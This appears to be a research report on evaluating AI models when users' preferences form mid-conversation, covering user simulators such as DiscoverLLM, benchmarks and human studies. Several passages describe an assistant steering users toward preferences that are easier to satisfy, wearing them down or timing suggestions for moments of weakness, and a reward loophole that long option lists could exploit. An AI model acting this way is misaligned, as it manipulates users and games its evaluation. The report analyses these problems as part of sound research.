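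This account suits a user whose preferences form as she goes along. Ruth may have had a vague wish to become someone who makes things, and a pottery course would then help her pursue it. If she didn't, the assistant wasn't serving an aspiration of hers, although one could begin in the conversation. Callard emphasises a person's own effort, which suggests looking at what Ruth does next. The value is becoming hers if she practises, forms opinions about glazes and finds a teacher the assistant never mentioned, but probably not if she loses interest whenever the assistant stops encouraging her.

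Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves and takes a weighted average of their values. For each option, he counts the future selves who would exist if the person chose it. Suppose Ruth's initial self gets weight *w* and her later self gets the rest. If the assistant leaves her alone, her values stay the same and the quiet month scores 6. If it persuades her, the courses score

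3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*.

The two options tie at *w* = ½. The courses win if her later self gets more weight, and the quiet month wins if her initial self does. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew argues that a person owes some weight to her future selves because her decision affects them, and perhaps to her past selves because they may have made sacrifices for her. But this argument doesn't determine how much weight each self should get. Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, and that different selves' values may not be comparable on one scale.

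If the initial self has no preference between the options, it adds little to the average, so the later self largely decides. If the assistant could make Ruth value courses at 9 or quiet months at 8, Pettigrew's average would favour the courses because they produce the keener self. Choosing this way seems acceptable when Ruth does it for herself, but it is a dangerous goal for an assistant that can create enthusiasm. At the other extreme, the philosopher Christoph Fehige argued that creating a preference and then satisfying it does no good, and that what matters is avoiding frustrated preferences. On his view, the assistant earns no credit for Ruth's happy month of courses. This also seems wrong, since people are often grateful for interests that a friend gave them.

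### Judging how the preference formed

Bob and Diana have the same scores, but their preferences change in different ways. Bob comes to believe falsehoods, whereas Diana can recognise the nudge and ignore it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't let people score the change itself directly. Ruth might say "Show me some options, but don't try to sell me any" before she has any idea how to spend the month.

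This suggests testing how a preference formed instead of deciding which self should judge it. Four tests seem especially relevant:

- **Disclosed influence:** Ruth knows which ideas came from the assistant and whether anyone gains if she accepts them.
- **Alternatives seen:** She considered other serious options before settling on one.
- **Reversibility:** She can change her mind at a reasonable cost.
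- **No false beliefs:** Her preference doesn't depend on something untrue.

Researchers can check much of this against the transcript and the prices, and by asking Ruth a few questions. They need to examine the product's design as well as the assistant's words. Kanwal and Tran treat these separately in their model, because designers choose how an interface presents and frames options. Even if the plan is honest, a large "Book now" button beside it could rush Ruth.

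Each test has limits. The labelled replies in the sycophancy experiments showed that disclosure may not weaken the influence. No conversation can cover every alternative, so someone has to decide which ones are serious. In favour of reversibility, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested easing into big decisions and keeping a way out, as couples do when they live together before marrying. But cancelling a course wouldn't restore Ruth's old contentment with a quiet month. Many good changes are also irreversible, such as when a novel changes how someone sees their family.

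A process can also pass all four tests and still seem wrong. Suppose the assistant shows Ruth three good plans and says it finds courses easiest to arrange. Every evening for three weeks, it mentions one more true and attractive fact about the courses, until she gives in and comes to like the idea. She knows where the idea came from, has seen the alternatives, can cancel for free and believes nothing false, but the assistant has worn her down. Or it might learn that she agrees to things more readily late at night, and save its honest suggestions for then. Researchers could add tests for pressure and timing, but other tactics might pass those too.

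Other problems appear only across many users. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work less varied overall. If assistant X honestly suggests sailing to everyone, each user may pass all four tests, yet a hundred people who might have developed different interests could all end up wanting to sail. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the range of plans among X's users with the range among similar people who planned their month alone.

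## Simulated users whose intent forms during the conversation

Researchers can stop an assistant from changing the standard it is judged by if they fix that standard before the conversation starts. One way is to use a *user simulator*, a program, usually a language model, that plays the user in training or evaluation. The researchers decide what the simulated user wants, hide it from the assistant, and score the assistant on how well it finds out what the user wants and provides it. Simulated users are also cheap enough to train an assistant on thousands of them.

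Most simulators give the user a complete target, so they test how well an assistant handles intent that the user has but hasn't stated. DiscoverLLM, the training method that the essay example comes from, uses simulated users who know only part of their target and find the rest by reacting to what they see.

### Users who already know the answer

*CollabLLM* (2025) trains a model by simulating how a conversation might continue after each reply, and rewards the reply for its estimated contribution to the final result. According to Kim and colleagues, the simulated user in the document-writing task has a complete reference article in mind, and the score depends on how closely the assistant's final text matches it. The trained model performed 18.5% better than the baselines on average. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time participants spent by 10.4%.

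Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, hide only part of the target. They start with a very detailed description of a photograph, which a language model splits into separate details, such as the colour of a car. They remove between 1 and 15 details, and a model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The simulated user keeps the full description but reveals a detail only if the assistant asks about it. The assistant then writes its own description and scores

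recovered utility = hidden details in the final description / all hidden details.

The aim is to teach the assistant to ask questions whose answers allow a much better result. For a picture of a family at breakfast, meant for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table helps more than asking about the food.

When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail and the simulated user answered every question, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without any questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% afterwards, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

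The researchers then had 76 people describe photographs to the assistant and answer its questions for as long as they liked. The questions improved the image's score on an automated measure of similarity to the photograph by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one. People answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one. But they could look at the photograph the whole time, and Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing on people whose preferences are uncertain or changing.

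*π-BENCH* (2026) tests assistants on longer projects. Simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a trainee lawyer, set 100 tasks and leave out some requirements, such as a file-naming rule from an earlier session. A hidden intent counts as *completed* if the assistant meets it without being told, *inferred* if the assistant asks a focused question about it, and *provided* if the user has to volunteer it. The main score is

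proactivity = (completed + inferred) / all hidden intents.

If a task has ten hidden intents, and the assistant meets three without asking and asks about another four, it scores 70% for proactivity. A separate completeness score is the share of checks that the finished work passes. GPT-5.4 averaged 67.0% for proactivity and 65.6% for completeness, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 65.5% and 67.6%. Newer models have since replaced both.

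*LifeSim* also separately scores how well a model recognises the simulated user's stated and unstated intentions. GPT-5 scored 79.5 out of 100 on stated intentions but only 52.2 on unstated ones.

All of these simulated users have their answers ready before the conversation begins. That makes them a fair test of whether an assistant will find out about the wedding in a participant's diary, but a poor one of whether it can help her notice that she is tired, because a simulated version of her would say she wanted rest as soon as the assistant asked. An assistant trained on such users might keep asking the essay writer "What type of unique tone?" and wait for an answer the writer doesn't have.

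### Growing a tree from a finished story

Kim and colleagues designed DiscoverLLM's simulator so that questions like this fail. A simulated user's intent is a set of trees, each with a broad wish at its root and more specific wishes on its branches. In the essay example, one branch goes from a unique tone to a personal but composed one, and then to one that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

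A language model builds the trees from an existing piece of work, such as a story posted on Reddit:

1. It lists the requirements that the story meets, leaving out any that are obvious from the type of work or its topic.
2. It makes the list more general in stages, so that "tabby cat" becomes "cat" and then "pet", and it drops some items along the way.
3. It arranges all the versions into trees, with each specific requirement below the general one it refines.
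4. It writes a short opening request that mentions a few of the roots without revealing the other intents.

Each piece of work produced an average of 5.5 trees, with about 27 intents in total. Kim and colleagues had 38 crowdworkers check 314 links between a general intent and a more specific one below it. The workers judged that the two intents concerned the same aspect of the work in 85.7% of cases, and that the lower intent was meaningfully more specific in 85.1% of those cases.

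### What the simulated user can notice and say

Each intent is *undiscovered*, *emerging* or *discovered*. Suppose *I*ₜ is the set of intents the user has discovered by turn *t*, and *R*(*I*ₜ) contains the undiscovered intents directly below them in the trees. After the assistant replies, the set becomes

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {intents in *R*(*I*ₜ) that the reply engages}.

A draft engages an intent by satisfying it, and a question by asking about it directly. "Would you like a cat?" and a poem about a cat both engage the intent "cat", but "What kind of pet?" doesn't. In practice, the model that judges replies checks the intents down each branch in order, so a poem about a tabby cat can reveal "pet", "cat" and "tabby cat" in a single turn.

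A reply that misses an intent still counts towards it if the reply contains related alternatives. The simulator multiplies the number of these alternatives by 0.25 to get a score, then compares the score with the intent's threshold, which starts at a random value between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the threshold, the intent moves up one state and the threshold returns to its starting value. If not, the simulator subtracts the score from the threshold, which makes the intent easier to recognise next time.

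The simulated user can state only the intents it has discovered, but it can hint at an emerging one, for example by asking for "a smaller animal" when the hidden intent is a pet. If all its unsatisfied intents are undiscovered, it can say which aspect feels wrong but not how to change it. The essay writer who could ask only for "something different" was in this position.

The reward for each reply is

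newly discovered intents − min(0.001 × max(0, tokens − 250), 1).

Tokens are words or pieces of words. The first 250 carry no penalty, and the penalty then grows to its maximum of 1 at 1,250 tokens. For one later stage of training, the researchers raised the penalty-free threshold to 500 tokens.

### One turn worked through

Suppose a simulated user asks for help planning a free month and has discovered only one intent, that the month should be restful. Two undiscovered intents lie directly below it: staying by the sea and moving no more than once a week. The assistant replies with two sketches totalling 600 tokens, one of a month in a mountain hut and the other of a month in a cottage by a lake.

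| | What happens | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving no more than once a week | Both sketches satisfy it, so it becomes discovered | +1 |
| Staying by the sea | Two near-misses score 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which exceeds its threshold of 0.4, so it becomes emerging | 0 |
| Length | 350 tokens over the allowance, at 0.001 each | −0.35 |
| Total | | 0.65 |

The simulated user can now say she wants to stay put, and can hint that the location isn't quite right. Suppose the assistant next suggests a riverside inn and a canal boat. These score another 0.5, which again exceeds the threshold of 0.4, so "by the sea" becomes discovered. She now knows she wants the sea, although the assistant never mentioned it.

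If the threshold had been 0.8, the first reply would have lowered it to 0.3 and left the intent undiscovered. The second reply would have moved the intent to emerging.

### Results with simulated users

Kim and colleagues had two existing models reply to the simulated user at each turn, and continued the conversation with whichever reply earned the higher reward. They used these conversations to train versions of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The tests covered creative writing, technical writing and drawings in SVG, an image format written as code. Each conversation lasted five turns.

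*Discovery* is the share of intents that the simulated user discovered, leaving out those that every model uncovered and those that none did. *Satisfaction* is the share of the most specific intents that the finished work met, according to a judging model. These are the results for Qwen3-8B in creative writing, with the best-performing version of DiscoverLLM:

| | Discovery | Satisfaction | Tokens per conversation |
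|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.2 | 30.4 | 3,410 |
| Untrained, with instructions to help users discover their intent | 39.0 | 30.8 | 3,010 |
| DiscoverLLM | 45.2 | 33.7 | 2,050 |

The trained model uncovered more intents while writing about a third less than the better baseline. It had also learned to alternate between offering options and developing one of them, whereas the untrained model nearly always revised a single draft. Another version, trained only to imitate the selected conversations, offered options so often that its discovery score fell to 34.9. Offering options wasn't enough, because some specific intents came up only after the assistant had developed a draft.

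The results were less consistent elsewhere. In technical writing, the best Llama version of DiscoverLLM scored 49.0 for discovery, while untrained Llama scored 49.1. In creative writing, the Llama version with the highest discovery score (42.4) scored 28.4 for satisfaction, while untrained Llama scored 30.0. A model can apparently help a simulated user discover more of its intent and still be worse at satisfying it.

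The model from *CollabLLM*, which is also based on Llama, scored 37.3 for discovery in creative writing, slightly below untrained Llama's 38.2. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to ask clarifying questions that their simulated users couldn't answer. They also tested the models on simulated users of the *CollabLLM* type, who have a complete article in mind. DiscoverLLM's training in helping users discover their intent had not made it worse at drawing out intent that was already formed. It again did best, with a text-overlap score of 0.274, compared with 0.239 for untrained Llama and 0.214 for the *CollabLLM* model.

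A model trained and tested on the same simulator may learn its quirks, so Kim and colleagues also changed the simulator. They had models from OpenAI and Anthropic play the user instead of Google's, let the user attend to all its trees at once, and tripled the effect of near-misses. The lead over the best baseline stayed between 2.8 and 4.4 points. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on one model or one setting, but every version of the simulator used fixed trees.

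### Seventy-five people write something

Kim and colleagues also asked 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with an AI model. They randomly assigned each person to DiscoverLLM, the untrained Qwen3-8B, or the untrained model with instructions. Participants exchanged at least eight turns with the model and rated the interaction out of 10. Of those using DiscoverLLM, 84% gave it 8 or higher, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the model with instructions.

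These percentages fit three groups of 25, which would make them 21, 20 and 18 people. DiscoverLLM's 4-point lead over the untrained model would then be a difference of one person. The standard errors of the 4-point and 12-point gaps would be about 11 and 12 points, so both gaps could easily be due to chance. Neither the paper's discussion of the results nor its appendix on the study mentions a significance test.

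DiscoverLLM's users were also more satisfied with their finished writing, spent less time on it and gave higher ratings early in the conversation. The consistency of these results is mildly encouraging, but the ratings may have the usual biases of immediate satisfaction. Some participants said the model "anticipated what I was thinking". They might have said this because the model uncovered their latent intent, or because they adopted its ideas and came to think of them as their own.

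In the simulator, users never abandon an intent once they discover it. To check whether this was realistic, the researchers looked for changes of mind in the 75 conversations. They found genuine reversals in only four (5.3%), such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. A language model flagged the likely cases and people checked only those, so the true number could be higher. Participants also spent only about 15 minutes on the task, while someone who spends a month planning may change her mind several times.

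A low rate of reversals doesn't show that people were discovering latent preferences, either. A writer could accept the assistant's suggestion of a letter to a younger self and develop it steadily for eight turns without ever reversing a preference.

### A target that cannot move

The simulated user's awareness changes during the conversation, but what it would accept does not. The tree is a complete description of a finished story, and the simulator reveals it piece by piece. Under its instructions, the judging model decides whether a question lets the user "completely recall" an item, as if the user had only forgotten it.

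Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model discovery and not construction, so an assistant can bring out only what the user was already disposed to want. In this report's terms, the simulator represents latent intent. They argue that it also partly imitates construction, because the user can't mention an intent before it has come up and so appears to build its preferences from the conversation. But the underlying preferences are fixed. Two assistants that led the same simulated user through very different conversations would still uncover parts of the same tree, whereas a real user might leave one conversation wanting to sail and the other wanting a quiet month.

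An important advantage of the fixed tree is that an assistant can't raise its score by persuading the simulated user to want something easier to supply, the kind of persuasion that explained Ruth's high scores. But training doesn't discourage steering either, because an attractive suggestion outside the tree is penalized only for its length. When the trained assistant makes such a suggestion to someone like Ruth, she may adopt it.

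Developers could let simulated users adopt new intents during the conversation. But the current reward would give the assistant a point for each idea the user adopted, so it would learn to push ideas on users. Developers would need a way to distinguish new interests that users welcome from those they were merely persuaded to adopt, and the trees don't contain that information.

Kim and colleagues call their work a first step and say that letting users abandon intents would only make the task harder, since models already score low. Letting users abandon intents would probably also change which behaviour works best. An assistant whose users sometimes changed their minds would benefit from checking whether an earlier request still held, and the current simulator never rewards such checks.

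### Why a long list can pay

The reward also encourages long lists of options. Under Kim and colleagues' "Best-Alternative Rule", an intent counts as discovered if any option in a reply satisfies it, however poor the others are. Extra near-misses help too. Four together score 1, enough to exceed practically any threshold, so two replies with four near-misses each can take an intent from undiscovered to discovered.

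The length penalty discourages this only up to 1,250 tokens. Some invented figures show what happens beyond that point:

| Options | Tokens | Intents discovered | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1,250 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 2,500 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Doubling the list from 8 options to 16 carries no penalty and adds a point for one more discovery. Someone planning a holiday would have to read all 16, but the simulation doesn't model reading fatigue.

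Some of DiscoverLLM's real users found its options "overwhelming", and others found them "a bit standardised". The capped penalty is a poor explanation for these complaints, because the version they used had averaged about 570 tokens per reply in simulation, far below the cap. That version had little chance to learn to exploit the loophole, since its training data came from choosing between two replies at each turn. A model trained more intensively might learn to do so.

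Kim and colleagues capped the length penalty because they wanted discovery to matter more than brevity. When they trained a version without the penalty, its discovery score rose from 46.6 to 48.7 and its conversations were only 2.2% longer. The penalty therefore seems to have made little difference at that level of training, although both versions learned from conversations that the full reward had helped to select. The researchers conclude from participants' comments that the model needs to offer more varied options. That would help with the complaint that the options were standardised, but it might make people feel more overwhelmed. A penalty that kept growing with length, or one for each additional option, would address the complaint about feeling overwhelmed more directly.

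### How well simulated users predict real ones

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant on different simulators, keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user. Another was the same model further trained on what real people had written to chatbots. They then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants.

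The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% (±4.2 points) of comparisons against the original, so the training had no detectable benefit for real users, although the assistant had earned higher rewards from its own simulator. The assistant trained with the simulator based on human messages won 58.1% of comparisons against the original and 57.3% against the assistant trained with role-play (both ±3.8 points).

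On a benchmark built from real requests, the two trained assistants differed most in creative writing, where the second met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items. They did not differ reliably in mathematics or coding. Giving the role-playing model a real opening message and a personality narrowed the overall gap between the assistants, but using a larger model did not reliably do so.

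These findings are a reason for caution about DiscoverLLM, whose simulated users are also language models following instructions, and whose main results are in creative writing. But Suh and colleagues didn't test a simulator with intent trees, which may prevent some of the excessive clarity of ordinary role-play. Their own simulators also have a fixed intent, which another model summarises from the whole conversation, so the simulated user knows from the first turn what the real user may have worked out only on the last.

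*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, which tests AI agents on tasks such as handling retail customers' requests. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did, which would be particularly misleading on an open task.

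In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Developers therefore can't correct simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

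A simulator can be useful for training even if it doesn't imitate people closely. Pranav M R and colleagues assumed that users' patience runs out as a conversation goes on. They did not foresee that people would answer fewer questions when the questions were better. They suspect people stop once they feel they have said enough. Even so, the assistant they trained on simulated users did better with real ones.

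None of these studies tested whether simulated users' preferences form the way people's do. Researchers could test this by showing people and simulated users the same sequence of drafts and checking whether they end up with similar preferences.

### Testing X and Y on simulated holidaymakers

Suppose the researchers studying assistants X and Y want to test new versions on simulated users before recruiting more people. They need finished plans to build intent trees. If they used the plans their participants endorsed, each tree would favour the assistant that helped produce its plan, because the plan contains that assistant's ideas. X's users favoured X in the same way in the exchange of plans.

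Kim and colleagues built most of their trees from Reddit stories, news articles and drawings, but the ten travel plans they tested their models on were written by language models. A high score on the trees built from those plans may partly reflect a model's tendency to suggest what other language models would suggest. Plans that people made without an assistant would be a more neutral source.

The researchers would also have to check the simulator's predictions against real users. If it ranked Y above X, as in the endorsement survey, this would be weak evidence in its favour, because a coin toss would get the order right half the time. Correctly ranking five versions of the assistants would be stronger evidence, because a random ranking would be right only one time in 120.

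## Studies that follow people while their intent forms

To find out whether simulated users form preferences the way people do, researchers have to watch real people work out what they want, then contact them again later. Researchers who study search systems and those who study design software faced similar problems long before language models existed.

### Searching for something you can't describe

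Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, argued that people usually consult a search system because of an *anomalous state of knowledge*. They know that they don't know enough to solve a problem, but they can't specify what information would solve it. Search systems at the time looked for the document that most closely matched the request, which only makes sense if requests resemble answers. But a request comes from what the user doesn't know, while a document sets out what its author does know. Of the 35 people in their study, only two had needs that seemed suited to this kind of matching.

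Belkin and colleagues also expected the user's view of the problem to change with each exchange. Oddy's earlier program, THOMAS, let people search without writing a query. It showed them documents and used their reactions to choose the next ones, much as assistant Y does with its sketches.

Evaluators usually score search systems by *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the system finds, and *precision*, the share of its results that are relevant. Both require a fixed list of relevant documents, which doesn't exist if the user's needs keep changing. Belkin and colleagues proposed judging results by whether they help with the problem that prompted the search. This suits open tasks because the problem can stay the same while the user's wishes change. For example, a participant exhausted after leaving a job has the same problem before and after she thinks of going to the sea.

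In 2006 the information scientist Gary Marchionini distinguished looking something up from *exploratory search*, in which people search to learn or investigate. In their 2009 book on the subject, Ryen White and Resa Roth recommended measuring what people learn and how engaged they are, as well as how long they take and whether they succeed. These measures can conflict, since a user who learns that she has been looking for the wrong thing will probably take longer to finish.

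### An index for creative software

Cherry and Latulipe (2014), in *Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index*, illustrate the same difficulty with Microsoft Word. One can evaluate Word for mail merge by timing a clerk producing 100 form letters, but timing someone writing a short story would not show how well Word supports the writing.

Their *Creativity Support Index* has six factors: exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration, and whether the results were worth the effort. Users rate two statements about each factor from 0 to 10, so each factor gets a score out of 20. They also see every possible pair of factors, 15 in all, and choose the one that matters more for the task. The number of times they choose a factor is its weight, and the index is

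(sum of each factor's score × its weight) / 3.

The weights add up to 15 and the highest factor score is 20, so the maximum is 300/3, or 100.

Suppose two people give assistants X and Y identical ratings for planning a month, but one cares most about exploring ideas and the other about getting a good result quickly:

| Factor | Score for X | Score for Y | Explorer's weights | Busy person's weights |
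|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 8 | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| Results worth effort | 16 | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| Expressiveness | 10 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Enjoyment | 16 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Immersion | 12 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Collaboration | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The explorer's index is 59 for X and 72 for Y, while the busy person's is 69 for X and 64 for Y. The index can therefore differ because people want different things from the process, even if none of them had a target for the result.

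Cherry and Latulipe have users choose between the factors after they finish the task. By then, someone who has spent an hour comparing Y's sketches may have come to think that exploration matters. Researchers could also collect the weights beforehand and report both versions of the index. The ratings have the same weaknesses as other satisfaction scores, because people give them as soon as they finish. *The Reflection in Creative Experience Questionnaire* comes closer to measuring how intent forms, since it asks how people reflect while they create. Its developers do not claim to have confirmed its validity.

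### Scoring the process as well as the output

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduces HALIE, a broader framework for evaluating language models. Its measures can cover the output or the process, use the judgment of the user or a third party, and assess quality (such as accuracy) or preference (such as enjoyment), which makes eight kinds of measure. Standard benchmarks use only one of them, a third party's judgment of the output's quality.

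To study the process, HALIE records an *interaction trace* of the text on the screen at each step and what the user did next. Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 traces from people doing five kinds of task with four models from the GPT-3 era. The models are long out of date, but the disagreements between the measures are still useful.

In one task, 350 people worked on crosswords for about half an hour with a model's help. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but it made their answers reliably more accurate on only one, and people did worse with it on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook confident, fluent errors for help. For example, when someone asked which US vice president had resigned, TextDavinci answered Richard Nixon, who resigned as president.

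Writing metaphors was closer to an open task. People made the fewest edits to TextDavinci's suggestions, which might mean they liked those suggestions best. But they spent less time and made fewer requests per sentence with another model, Davinci.

The same behaviour can also mean opposite things. In a quiz, Lee and colleagues treated fewer requests to the model as a sign of efficiency, but in the crosswords they treated more requests as a sign that people wanted to engage with it. Someone who sends an assistant twelve messages about her free month may be enjoying the exploration or struggling to get a usable plan.

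Later user studies, including those in *CollabLLM* and *DiscoverLLM*, also recorded how long people took and how they rated the interaction. But a log of people's actions doesn't show what they wanted at the time.

### Four ways to record a changing preference

The most direct method is to ask people to state their goal several times. A participant might write "use the month well" at the start, "somewhere quiet" halfway through and "learn to sail" at the end. Researchers can check the transcript to see whether she mentioned sailing before or after the assistant did. If the assistant mentioned it first, she may still have recognised a wish she already had. Asking how sure she is each time helps researchers avoid counting a passing thought as a firm preference. Belkin and colleagues asked people in interviews to describe their problem, which is easier for someone who can't yet describe a solution.

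In a *think-aloud* study, participants say whatever comes into their heads as they work. This can capture reactions that they never type into the chat, such as a groan at the third museum in a travel plan. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon advised researchers to have people voice their thoughts without explaining them, because explaining can change how people think. Explanations can also be unreliable. In the choice-blindness experiments, people readily explained choices they hadn't made.

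A version history stores every draft of the plan and records who made each change. It shows when sailing entered the plan and which ideas the participant deleted, without interrupting her. But if she leaves a paragraph unchanged, the history doesn't show whether she likes it or is tired of editing.

Researchers can use the version history again in a delayed interview. They might first ask the participant whose idea sailing was, and then look at the history with her. If she remembers it as her own idea but the assistant suggested it, that is better evidence of unnoticed influence than the transcript alone. Her account of why she liked the idea may still be a reconstruction.

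### When the question changes the answer

Asking people about their intentions can change what they do, which researchers call the *mere-measurement effect*. In a 1980 experiment, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if asked. Nearly half predicted that they would. When a caller later made the request, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of people who hadn't. In the 1990s, consumer researchers found that asking households about their plans to buy a car made them more likely to buy one. Reviews of later experiments have found much smaller effects on average.

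The effect could be especially troublesome when people have no target, because a participant who has to write down what she wants may form a preference in order to answer, and the researchers would then have helped create what they meant to record.

To measure this influence, researchers can leave a random half of each assistant's users alone during the conversation and put the same final question to everybody. Suppose these are the shares who endorse their plans:

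| | Not asked about goals | Asked about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 55% | 65% |
| Assistant Y | 70% | 72% |

Y leads by 15 points among people who weren't questioned, but by only 7 among those who were, probably because the questions made X's users do some of the thinking that Y's sketches already prompt. A study that questioned everyone would have underestimated Y's advantage in ordinary use, where nobody asks users about their goals.

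### Goals set with a chatbot, two weeks later

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports an experiment in which the task was to choose goals, so participants were working out what they wanted. The researchers randomly assigned 517 employed adults to three groups and asked each person to set three career goals for the coming month. One group just typed in their goals. Another first answered five written questions about their work and priorities. The third talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The analysis covers the 323 people who completed a follow-up two weeks later and passed the attention checks.

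| | No support | Written questions | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Would recommend, asked on the day (0 to 10) | 4.73 | 5.47 | 6.83 |
| Goals unrelated to work | 13% | 11% | 40% |

The coach's users reported more progress than the group with no support, by 0.33 standard deviations (*Cohen's d*). They did not do reliably better than people who had answered the written questions. That comparison may slightly understate the coach's benefit, because the written exercise had a 20-minute minimum and 53 people dropped out of that group on the first day. Those who stayed may have been unusually persistent.

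On the day, people who used the coach were more willing to recommend it than the no-support group was to recommend its own system (d = 0.86). Two weeks later this difference had fallen to d = 0.32, and the coach no longer had a reliable lead over the written questions. The average rating across all three groups rose slightly, from 5.68 to 5.94, so the coach's lead must have shrunk at least partly because ratings in the other groups went up. Perhaps people came to value having set goals, whichever way they had done it. A developer who asked only on the first day would have concluded that the conversation added much more than it seemed to add later.

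Progress towards a goal isn't evidence that the goal suits the person, either. Schimpf and colleagues found that the coach made people feel more accountable for their goals than the written questions did, and their analysis suggests that this feeling contributed to progress. But the coach did not increase *self-concordance*, a measure of how much people pursue goals for their own reasons rather than from pressure or guilt. Someone may work hard on a goal mainly because she expects the chatbot to ask about it.

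The coach also changed which goals people chose. Participants were asked to set career goals, but 40% of the goals set with the coach concerned fitness, money, leisure or other parts of life. The coach was instructed to put the user's own priorities first, so the conversation may have uncovered latent wishes, but it may also have suggested new ones. Coach users who set at least one non-career goal scored higher on self-concordance than those who set only career goals, but the researchers didn't assign people to either kind of goal.

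### A week after the chatbot, and a month after

A chatbot's advantage can also shrink because people who didn't use it catch up. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026), 254 adults who had been through a breakup completed a questionnaire about their distress. About half then had a single conversation with a chatbot that challenged their negative beliefs about the breakup. Like the goal-setting study, this is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

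Among the 171 people who replied after seven days, distress had fallen by an average of 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group. After about a month, the average falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points. The respondents were not exactly the same each time, but the pattern suggests the chatbot mostly helped people feel better sooner. Measuring only at one week would have missed the control group's later improvement.

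The control group answered the same questions about distress as the chatbot group. Its improvement may have come from the passage of time or from thinking about the breakup to answer them. Menzel and colleagues had no group that skipped the first questionnaire, so their trial can't separate these explanations. Comparing the two groups does show what the conversation added to the questionnaire.

### Five days with a personalised assistant

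*Tailored to you* shows how opinions can change over several conversations. Its 992 participants talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, another had access to their earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire.

On the first day, people using either personalised version were less willing to act on its advice than people using the unpersonalised one, by between 0.3 and 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Willingness then rose in all three groups, and faster with the questionnaire version than with the unpersonalised one. A one-day study would therefore have made personalisation look worse than a five-day one. Ratings of usefulness and competence also rose from day to day in every group. People may have learned to use the chatbot better or grown used to it, and answering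 the same questions every day may also have contributed.

After the fifth conversation, participants answered three questions about whether they regretted sharing personal information. The groups' answers did not differ reliably. Participants were not asked whether they regretted following the advice, and nobody contacted them again after they had had time to act on it.

### A full design for the free month

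Researchers could combine these methods in a larger study of assistants X and Y:

| When | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Everyone | Researchers record budgets and fixed dates without telling the assistants, then assign people to X or Y at random |
| During the conversation | Everyone | The software saves the transcript and each version of the plan |
| During the conversation | A random half of each group | Participants state their goals at the start, middle and end |
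| Two weeks later | Everyone | Participants read the facts about their plan, then keep, change or drop it |
| Immediately afterwards | A random quarter of each group | Participants rate their own plan, another by the same assistant and one by the other assistant |
| A month after the time off | Everyone | Researchers ask by phone or email what people did and what they regret |
| After that survey | 20 people from each group | Researchers interview participants about their version histories |

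Participants answer the endorsement question before the exchange of plans because seeing a rival plan could change their standards. It could also change what they do with their month, so only a quarter of each group takes part in the exchange. That is enough people to detect a preference as large as the three-point one in the earlier example. If the gap between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the average gap across 40 people has a standard error of about 0.4.

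The final survey should take place outside the app. People who have stopped using the app won't see a question inside it, and a reminder from the app might bring them back and inflate the count of returning users. The goal-setting trial also suggests that people may behave differently if they expect their assistant to check on them.

### How many people

The main outcome is informed endorsement, which was 55% for X and 70% for Y in the earlier example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level, the researchers need

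n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.55)² ≈ 160

people in each group. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The original study, with 100 people per group, had only about a 60% chance of detecting this gap.

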